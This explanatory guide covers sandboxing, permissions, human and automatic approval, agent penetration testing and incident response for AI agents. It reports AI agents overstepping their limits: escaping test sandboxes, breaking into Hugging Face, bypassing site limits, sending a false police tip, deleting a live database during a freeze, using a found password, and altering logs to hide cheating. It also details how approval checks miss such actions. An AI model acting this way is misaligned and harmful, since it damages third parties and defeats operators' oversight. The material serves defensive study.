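- The boundary suits the worst code that might run there. A container may be enough for building the company's own software, but a stranger's exploit calls for a microVM or separate hardware.
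- The agent can reach nothing outside, or only destinations on a short list that it can't change and that don't forward data elsewhere.
- It has no credential that would matter if someone misused it until it expired.
- Limits on time, memory and spending stop the job automatically.
- Nothing that comes out runs anywhere else, or becomes part of a product, until a person or a reliable test has checked it.
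- The harness tests the limits before each job, for example by trying to open an outside connection and read a forbidden file from inside, and doesn't start the agent if either attempt succeeds.

The last condition catches wrong settings, which are easy to miss when a sandbox otherwise seems to work. Wang and Zheng ran 10 such checks on Sandlock and Ghosh ran 13 on Tracekit Box, and all of them passed. These checks can't show that a boundary would hold against a skilled attacker, which is one reason to keep valuable things off the host as well.

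The image-library job meets all seven conditions. Malware that reveals its purpose only after contacting its real server doesn't meet them all, because the team would have to connect it to the attacker. An analyst can often give it a simulated internet instead, and should watch the whole session if that fails. An agent that needs an administrator's password for a live system also doesn't meet them all, however strong its sandbox, because the damage would happen on that system.

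## Permissions and human approval for actions on live systems

An agent updating a company's web server can rehearse on a copy in a sandbox, but it eventually has to change the live server, and customers will notice if the website doesn't restart. For work like this, safety depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do and who must approve its actions beforehand.

### Writing an agent's permissions

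Suppose a company wants an agent to install security updates on the 30 servers that run its online shop. Someone should settle six things before the agent gets a password:

1. Create an account that only this agent uses. If the agent borrows an engineer's account, the logs can't show which of them did what, and the agent inherits every right the engineer has collected over the years.
2. Name the systems. "Shop-01 to shop-30" is better than "the web servers", which might include the payment server.
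3. List the allowed actions and have the account refuse everything else. This agent may read logs, install updates from an approved list and restart the web service.
4. Set a time limit. The account works from 1 to 5 a.m. on one named night, and then its password expires.
5. Set a spending limit, and a similar limit on damage. The agent may spend $50 on model usage and may work on only two servers at a time.
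6. Name an owner, who answers for what the agent does and removes its permissions when the job ends.

One broad entry can make a list of allowed actions pointless. Permission to run any Python script, for example, allows almost anything the account can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules for shell commands by June, and that many of those rules allowed any program in a given language to run.

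The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), files inside a project can't switch Claude Code into the modes that replace or skip human approval. This matters because a stranger, or the agent itself, may have written those files.

An account's technical rights can't cover every limit. A limit such as "delete only Alex's files" may have to be written in the agent's instructions, and people often leave such limits out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and the similar open-source agent Qwen Code. Each product has an automatic checker, a language model that decides whether an action is within the user's request. The checkers approved 54 to 93% of the actions that went beyond the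 request. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that the agent broke wasn't in the request or in anything its tools had returned. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that it should keep colleagues' files.

The researchers then added the missing rules and had the checkers judge the same actions again. This time the checkers let through 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

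This is good evidence for writing the scope down, but a real owner should expect a smaller benefit. The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope vague, and the researchers took their rules from its answer key, so the rules were complete. The test also did not include an attacker trying to mislead the checkers.

### Four ways to arrange approval

| What a person approves | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
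| Every action | An agent that takes a few serious actions a day | People stop reading the requests |
| Only actions that are hard to undo | Work whose actions someone has sorted in advance | A harmful action in the wrong category runs unseen |
| A whole plan | Work with predictable steps | The agent may meet something the plan doesn't cover |
| Only what an automatic check flags | Large numbers of small actions | Nobody sees what the check misses |

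Approving a whole plan would suit the shop's updates. In the afternoon, an engineer reads the plan, which lists the servers the agent will update, their order and how the agent will reverse a failed update. At night, the harness compares each action with the plan and holds any that differ until someone is awake.

People seem to review plans more critically than individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single action. Some of those rejections will be about taste or wasted effort, so the gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

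Companies that sell agents have moved away from asking a person to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers either a confirmation or a handover, in which a person can change the details of an action before it runs. Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person for approval.

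Standing rules can also cut the number of requests, but only if people use them to decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required. People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, and people who saw only the actions a model passed on to them blocked 53.9%. A third group, who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only about 40%.

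The third group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Under those rules, 148 unwanted actions ran, and a person had approved 133 of them. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport, which most people allowed. Still, a security team that writes standing rules should mark as many actions as it can "allow" or "never", because "ask" only postpones the decision.

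### What the approver needs to see

The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which it also deletes the source code and its history. The command follows instructions stored in one of the project's files, so a person who sees only the command can't tell what it will delete.

Requests like this have caused losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the harness approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

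For one of the shop's servers, a useful request might look like this:

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Install the approved OpenSSL update on shop-07 and restart its web service |
| Reason | Attackers are using a flaw in the installed version |
| Expected effect | Shop-07 goes offline for about 40 seconds, and the other servers take over its customers |
| Evidence | The same update worked on a test copy an hour ago |
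| Main risk | The payment plug-in may not start with the new version |
| Way to undo it | Restore last night's snapshot, which took six minutes in a rehearsal. Orders are in a separate database and stay intact. |
| If nobody answers | The server keeps the old version until morning |

The harness should fill in whatever it can measure, such as the exact target and the result of the test, because the agent's description may be wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that every request should show whether the action is recoverable. It also points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. Anyone who rejects a command should therefore also say which result they don't want.

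Wu and colleagues built Caper, an approval system that runs each command in a container it can roll back, then lists the files that changed, the connections the command attempted and the secrets it read. A language model compares this list with the user's task and decides whether to keep the changes. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, an agent caused harm in 6.7% of cases with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. When the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

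The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests are only indirect evidence about what helps human approvers. Caper can't roll back anything outside its container, such as an email or a payment, so it blocks outside connections during the trial. On a live system, the closest equivalent is a trial on a recent copy, but the copy may differ from the real server in a setting that affects the result.

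### Automatic checks and what they miss

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model instead of a person to approve actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project, and sends riskier actions to the model for approval. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the material the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness escalates to a person.

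Anthropic tested the check on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The check let through 17% of them, or about nine. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

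Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, 0.5% of which would do harm:

2,000 × 0.005 × 0.17 = 1.7

The check stops about eight of the ten harmful actions each day and lets through 1.7, or around 50 a month. It also blocks about eight harmless actions a day, roughly half of everything it blocks. If it missed 30% of harmful actions, three would get through each day.

The company can tolerate 1.7 missed harmful actions a day if the worst of them restarts a test server at a bad moment. But if the worst deletes the customer database, even one a year is too many. Keeping to one a year would require a check that misses no more than 1 harmful action in 3,650, and no check comes close to that. The limits on damage therefore can't depend on the check. The agent's account should not have permission to delete the database, and backups should be kept where the account can't reach them.

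Using a stronger model for the check may not help much. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's checker to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the model refused to judge the doubtful cases, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of legitimate actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

In some cases, checkers need to see more than the command. A command to cancel job 5512, for example, doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test across nine models, with the scope rules already in place, checkers missed 60% of improper cancellations when they saw only the command and 4% when they also saw what the agent's tools had returned. Anthropic withholds those results because an attacker may have written them. To avoid this conflict, an ordinary program could look up the job's owner and give the checker only the name.

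### Whether a person who approves everything adds safety

If someone approves every request, their approval only delays the agent. Critics of human approval say this is what usually happens. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

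Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes in public projects during 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

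Extra approval requests could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then gradually tires. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the gate sent 64% of actions to the reviewer. Sending all of them raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 42% to 57%. An attacker could also exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among dozens of dull ones. These results depend on how Turan assumed people tire, so they show a possible risk without measuring how common it is.

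A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 1,990 of the 2,000 actions, or 99.5%. So the 97% approval rate for single requests in Claude Code is, by itself, weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's planted commands are much better evidence, because each one had a right answer.

The testers were also working on someone else's code, in an environment built for the study. An engineer who gets one request a week to restart the company's own payment server plausibly has more reason to read it, but none of these studies measured this. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production (live) systems, and says that auto mode does not replace that review.

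Anthropic's test gives little support to a third reply, that a person and an automatic check might catch different things. People refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Critics of human approval are right about routine requests. Reviewing 2,000 a day at five seconds each would take nearly three hours, and by the end the reviewer would catch almost nothing. But the critics haven't shown that approval fails for rare and serious actions, where reviews take little time and a mistake can do great harm. A team can test its approvers by occasionally planting a harmless request that they should refuse. If they keep approving these requests, the team should send them fewer requests and remove some of the agent's permissions. Yu, Jia and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having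 someone else recheck long runs of approvals.

### Penetration testing by agents

A penetration test needs all of these controls because the agent attacks systems that people are using. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a Stanford-led study, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional had up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS, which can investigate several targets at once.

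| Tester | Reports | Valid | False or duplicate | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 | About $60 each, at typical rates |
| ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | $18 |

The version with several models came second overall in a scoring system that gave more points for severity and technical difficulty. Both versions broke into an old management server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. But the agents made mistakes that a person looking at a screen would avoid. One took the reply "200 OK" as proof that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had sent it back to the login page.

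A researcher watched the agents at all times, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The researchers could stop an agent in three independent ways: ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No agent left the permitted networks. The result therefore applies to closely supervised agents, and the $18 an hour excludes the supervisors, who would probably cost more than the model. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

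Findings can cost far less in a laboratory. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding on a practice network deliberately filled with flaws. A company whose network had fewer flaws would pay more per finding.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when human testers use a model. The study matched 40 testers by experience into 20 pairs and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Every tester had eight hours on an identical test network and the same written scope.

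| | Without a model | With a model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | None |
| Testers who went out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts. Excluding them and their partners, 11 of the 16 remaining testers with a model still went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without one. Having a person in charge didn't keep these agents within bounds. The Stanford-led study had no such incidents, but it used different models, a different network and much closer supervision, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

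Yu, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with testing experience. Among the 60 who usually give a model a whole goal, 43% named straying out of scope as one of their main problems, compared with 6% of those who use it only for small tasks. One respondent explained that compressing a long session to fit the model's context window can lose the scope boundaries. A firewall that blocks every address outside the scope still works when this happens.

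### Rules of engagement for a test by an agent

The rules below are for a three-night test of the online shop. Several are adapted from the instructions that Lin and colleagues gave their testers and agents.

- The owner of every system in the test has agreed in writing, including the hosting company.
- The targets are shop-01 to shop-30. Anything else the agent discovers is out of scope until the test's owner adds it in writing, and a firewall on the agent's machine enforces the list.
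- The agent works from 1 to 5 a.m. on the three named nights, from its own account, with $500 for model usage.
- It may scan at a limited speed, read pages and check for flaws in ways that change nothing. It may try at most two default passwords per account, so that it doesn't lock anyone out.
- It must ask before it runs an exploit, uses a password it has found, moves from one server to another or restarts anything. Each request states the expected effect and the way to undo it.
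- It must never delete or alter customers' data, overload a service or send deceptive messages to staff. If it finds a way to do one of these, it reports the weakness without trying it.
- If it reaches customers' data, it records the least it needs as proof and goes no further.
- All findings stay on the test machine. The agent may not use public websites to store or receive data.
- It lists every file, account and program it leaves behind, and the shop's engineers check that these are gone afterwards.
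- A person reproduces each finding before it goes into the final report.
- One tester watches the agent and one engineer watches the shop throughout, and either can end the test without asking the other.

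## Stopping an agent and recovering from unintended actions

A tester who stops an agent still has to find out what it had already done. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into real companies, sent a false report to the police and deleted a live database, all without anyone asking them to. In some cases, the people in charge found out days or months later.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

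In July 2026, OpenAI was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions online. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal store of software packages, and the agents exploited flaws in that store to escape the test environment.

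Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they expected to find the answers. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for other internal services. Within 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI says they also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

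Despite earlier signs, OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store during training | A team saw some of this activity at about that time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
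| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | The next day, responders found that agents had administrator access, and took the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | It had rebuilt the store and restarted its security tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 19 July | Took over machines in OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |

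In the five and a half hours between the last alert and the first attempt to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using that family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI has since restricted network access and moved high-risk code into virtual machines. It now monitors models' written reasoning during training and tests. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

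### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic did not name any of the organisations.

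Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

Anthropic called the real-world impact of these actions minimal. That seems fair for this tip, which was marked as spam, but a more believable one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

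Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than those it disclosed on 30 July, when it said three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

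### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and describing the work in public posts. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it confirmed the deletion and told him he couldn't get the data back, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the product would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

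### Four causes

*A badly stated task* played a part in several of the tests. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were not solved by any model. Some may be impossible, and an agent that must keep working on an impossible task has no legitimate way to succeed. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in messages they left for one another.

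Anthropic's July cases are clearer evidence for this cause. Claude's instructions falsely stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic eventually found four such cases, all in tests built by the same partner.

Accurate instructions might not have prevented these incidents. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had instructed the models to avoid the internet, and that researchers didn't yet know how far the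 agent had believed the situation was fictional. A clear statement of the limits might have been enough if the agent had treated real systems as part of an exercise, but probably not if it had recognised that they were real.

*Excessive access* is the best-supported cause of the Replit deletion. The same command would have done no lasting harm if the agent had been able to reach only a copy of the database. Access also mattered at OpenAI. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that a test environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed off. OpenAI had also given many agents the same password for the store, which let them leave messages there. It later removed the store from these test machines, so the tests apparently didn't require it.

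*Persisting past a restriction* is best documented at OpenAI. The company had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and some of its training had rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message exchange. Claude's use of link shorteners is a milder example. The false tip may not be an example, since Anthropic hasn't said whether anything tried to stop Claude from sending the form. The Replit agent did break a restriction, but one that existed only as an instruction. It isn't possible to tell from Lemkin's posts whether the agent had lost track of the instruction or wrongly decided that it didn't apply.

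*Weak monitoring* gave these actions more time to do harm, though it didn't cause any of them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor its evaluation systems by default. When an internal deployment of Mythos gained unauthorised access, Anthropic found out from an email the model sent to a researcher who was out at lunch. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do.

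Better detection alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem. Its monitoring tool worked on 27 June and responders identified the source, but they let the test continue, apparently because strange network activity seemed normal for a hacking benchmark.

### How these tests differ from ordinary security work

OpenAI's test conditions were very different from a security team's usual ones. The company had removed the filters that block hacking requests, allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and given the agents the task of attacking software. After the incident, OpenAI built another test to measure how often agents attack systems outside their task. Agents did so less than a hundredth as often with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's commercial coding product as with the simpler research instructions. The product's automatic reviewer would also have flagged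 most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product.

Ordinary companies still have reason to worry. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, is a commercial model, though its safeguards had been reduced. Some of Claude's unintended actions happened during internal use, and Lemkin was an ordinary customer. Security teams with approved access to less restricted models are closer to OpenAI's test conditions than most customers are. An agent with access to a company's only copy of its customer records can do serious damage with one mistaken command.

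### Ten practices from US agencies

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary advice titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.

The agencies define a *control incident* as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in control. The limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection. A *near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

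On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get online through the package store, which fits the definition of a near miss. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The agencies distinguish the two by whether the system is the source of the trouble or its target. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for example through an unauthorised payment or, as in Philadelphia, an unauthorised message to a stranger. The word "significant" is open to interpretation in small cases. The agencies have postponed a common severity scale, so for now each organisation has to write its own.

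*Preparing* covers the first two practices. The first is to put technical controls in place, including least privilege, a network allowlist, single-use machines and a quick way to stop an agent. Agents should communicate only through intended channels, which OpenAI's agents did not do. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The second is to prepare people by agreeing in advance what counts as an incident, running drills, working with outside auditors and giving outsiders a way to report problems.

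*Detecting* requires monitoring for unexpected activity (practice 3) and making sure that the monitors work and are secure (practice 4). The second is easy to neglect. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

*Responding* means collecting and analysing evidence (5) and shutting down the undesired activity (6), not necessarily in that order. If an agent is still deleting files, the responder should stop it first, while preserving as much evidence as possible.

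The one practice for *recovering* (7) is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's experience in early July shows why. It fixed the flaws it had found in the package store and restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had fixed specific flaws, but its agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out and the same store to search.

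*Reporting* covers coordinating with affected parties (8), notifying the government (9) and sharing information publicly (10). OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected the two investigations, and told the public the next day.

The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that use such agents. In its press release, however, NSA (2026) urges every organisation using SI to adopt the practices.

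### What the practices offer victims

Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote the practices for whoever runs the agent. They advise the operator to listen to victims and coordinate with them, but they don't give victims a plan of their own.

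Ordinary incident guidance can help a victim contain a break-in by someone else's agent, because the defence is much the same as against a criminal. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. But it reported the attack to the police as if a criminal were behind it, and had no way to ask the operator to stop. A victim in that position also needs to find the operator quickly, then get the operator's logs and a list of every credential the agent took.

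SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their plans cover whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. Few plans written before July 2026 are likely to cover this. NIST may fill part of the gap. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed, as future work, updating NIST's general incident guidance and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

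### A procedure for an ordinary organisation

Suppose the online shop's agent is installing updates on the shop's 30 servers one night. The updater first saves the old version to a disk that all the servers share, and at 2:10 a.m. the disk is full. The agent's account can't delete files, but one of the logs it is allowed to read contains an administrator's password for the disk. The agent uses that password to delete a large folder called "returns-tmp", which holds photos that customers sent with their refund requests. At 2:40 a monitoring program detects the deletions and wakes the engineer on duty.

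This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to use the password, and using it got around a limit on the agent's account. The agencies' definition would exclude the incident if an attacker had planted an instruction in the log. The engineer can't know at 2:40 whether that happened and should follow the same steps either way.

1. Halt the agent. Whoever is on duty should be able to do this without asking its owner. The engineer stops it through the harness at 2:44, then looks for other copies, queued jobs and automatic restarts. Twelve servers are finished and two are halfway through an update, so the engineer takes those two out of service. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to prove that an alert is false. For an agent that can change live data, five would be more sensible.

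2. Cut its network. The harness may be faulty, so a firewall that the agent can't change should also block its machine. The engineer leaves the machine switched on to keep the evidence in its memory. The shop itself stays online. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking a live service, and what doing nothing would cost.

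3. Revoke credentials, including any the agent could have read. The engineer disables the agent's account, ends its open sessions and changes the disk's password. The shop's website turns out to use the same password, so customers can't upload photos for six minutes. Saul also recommends keeping a list of the accounts and keys that programs use, which would have warned the engineer about this.

4. Preserve the logs. Before repairing anything, the engineer copies the harness's record, the disk's own log and the contents of the agent's machine to a place that none of the agent's credentials can reach. The disk keeps its log for only seven days. An agent's own messages are weaker evidence than records kept outside it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating, though the attempts it saw didn't change the logs that its monitors used.

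5. Find what changed. The harness's record shows one deletion command, and the disk's log shows that it removed 4,180 photos. The log also shows that nobody used the password from another machine. The engineer then searches the agent's earlier runs and finds that it had tried the same password three nights before, when the disk happened to be offline. That was a near miss, and nobody had noticed it.

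6. Restore. The agent reports that the photos are gone for good, but Lemkin's experience is a good reason to check. The engineer restores the 11 p.m. backup to a separate folder and compares it with the log. It contains 4,171 of the photos. The other nine arrived after 11 p.m. and are lost. The engineer returns the two unfinished servers to their last snapshots and compares the twelve finished ones with the approved list of updates.

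7. Tell those affected. The shop explains to nine customers what happened and asks them to send their photos again. If the agent had entered another company's systems, that company would need to know within hours, along with the times, network addresses and accounts involved, so that it could search its own logs. The shop's lawyer checks whether the law requires a report.

8. Decide whether to resume. Someone other than the agent's owner should make this decision, after checking each cause separately. The new instructions tell the agent to stop and report if a disk is full. The password is no longer in the logs, and the disk now refuses connections from the agent's machine. The monitoring program raises an alert after 20 deletions instead of several thousand. The team then fills the disk on a test copy and runs the agent 20 times to see whether it stops.

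Even if the agent stops all 20 times, it might still fail in as many as one run in seven, so the block on the disk matters more than the test. Eighteen servers still have a flaw that attackers are using, so the engineer updates them by hand before morning. The agent's next job is to work on two servers while someone watches.

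## Official guidance, law and access rules

The shop's lawyer must find out whether any law requires a report about the deleted photos. Other rules also apply to the agent, and the risks of ignoring them differ. Authorities can fine a company or prosecute its staff for breaking the law. Official advice carries no penalty of its own, though a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Industry standards are voluntary unless a contract makes them binding, as card companies' contracts do with their payment-security standard, PCI DSS. Model providers set conditions of use and can cut off customers who break them.

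### Laws on vulnerabilities, incidents and AI

The EU has no separate law for security agents, so a company has largely the same duties whether a person or a model does the work.

| EU law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | A warning to the authorities within 24 hours about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 11 September 2026 |
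| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same makers | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release, and security fixes throughout the support period | 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed industries | A warning about a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice | 18 October 2024, though many countries passed their own versions later |
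| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | A report of a data breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of systems in listed areas | Human oversight, logs and protection against attack | 2 August 2026 for most, in the Act as passed in 2024 |

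When a maker learns that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in its product, the Cyber Resilience Act gives it 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours from the same moment to send a fuller one. A model's discovery of a new flaw doesn't start either deadline. The final report is due within 14 days of the release of a fix. These duties also cover products sold before the Act.

The Act leaves at least two questions open for companies that work with agents. The first is about the duty to report exploited flaws. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's package store. If that happened now, it isn't clear that the store's maker would have to report it, because an agent that strays during a test may not count as a malicious actor. The second is about the ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. By December 2027, a company that scans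 its code with a model may have thousands of unchecked findings. An unchecked finding is arguably not yet a known vulnerability, but a company that deliberately left serious ones unread would have a weak defence.

From the same date, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Volunteers who publish code without commercial purpose have no duties under the Act, but they may receive many more reports because of it.

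The AI Act has a limited effect on security teams. Its high-risk list includes safety components of water, gas and electricity supplies, but an explanatory recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that scans code is unlikely to be high-risk. An agent that scores individual employees for suspicious behaviour is more likely to be, because the list also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company with a high-risk system should check the dates in the current consolidated text.

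Under GDPR, a breach includes the accidental loss of personal data, whoever or whatever caused it. If the shop is in the EU, it must record the loss of its customers' photos. It probably doesn't have to report the loss to the data-protection authority, because losing nine pictures of damaged goods puts nobody at risk. If the photos had shown injuries or home addresses and the agent had sent them to a stranger, the shop would probably have had to report the breach. A company that sends customers' data to a hosted model needs a data-processing contract with the provider.

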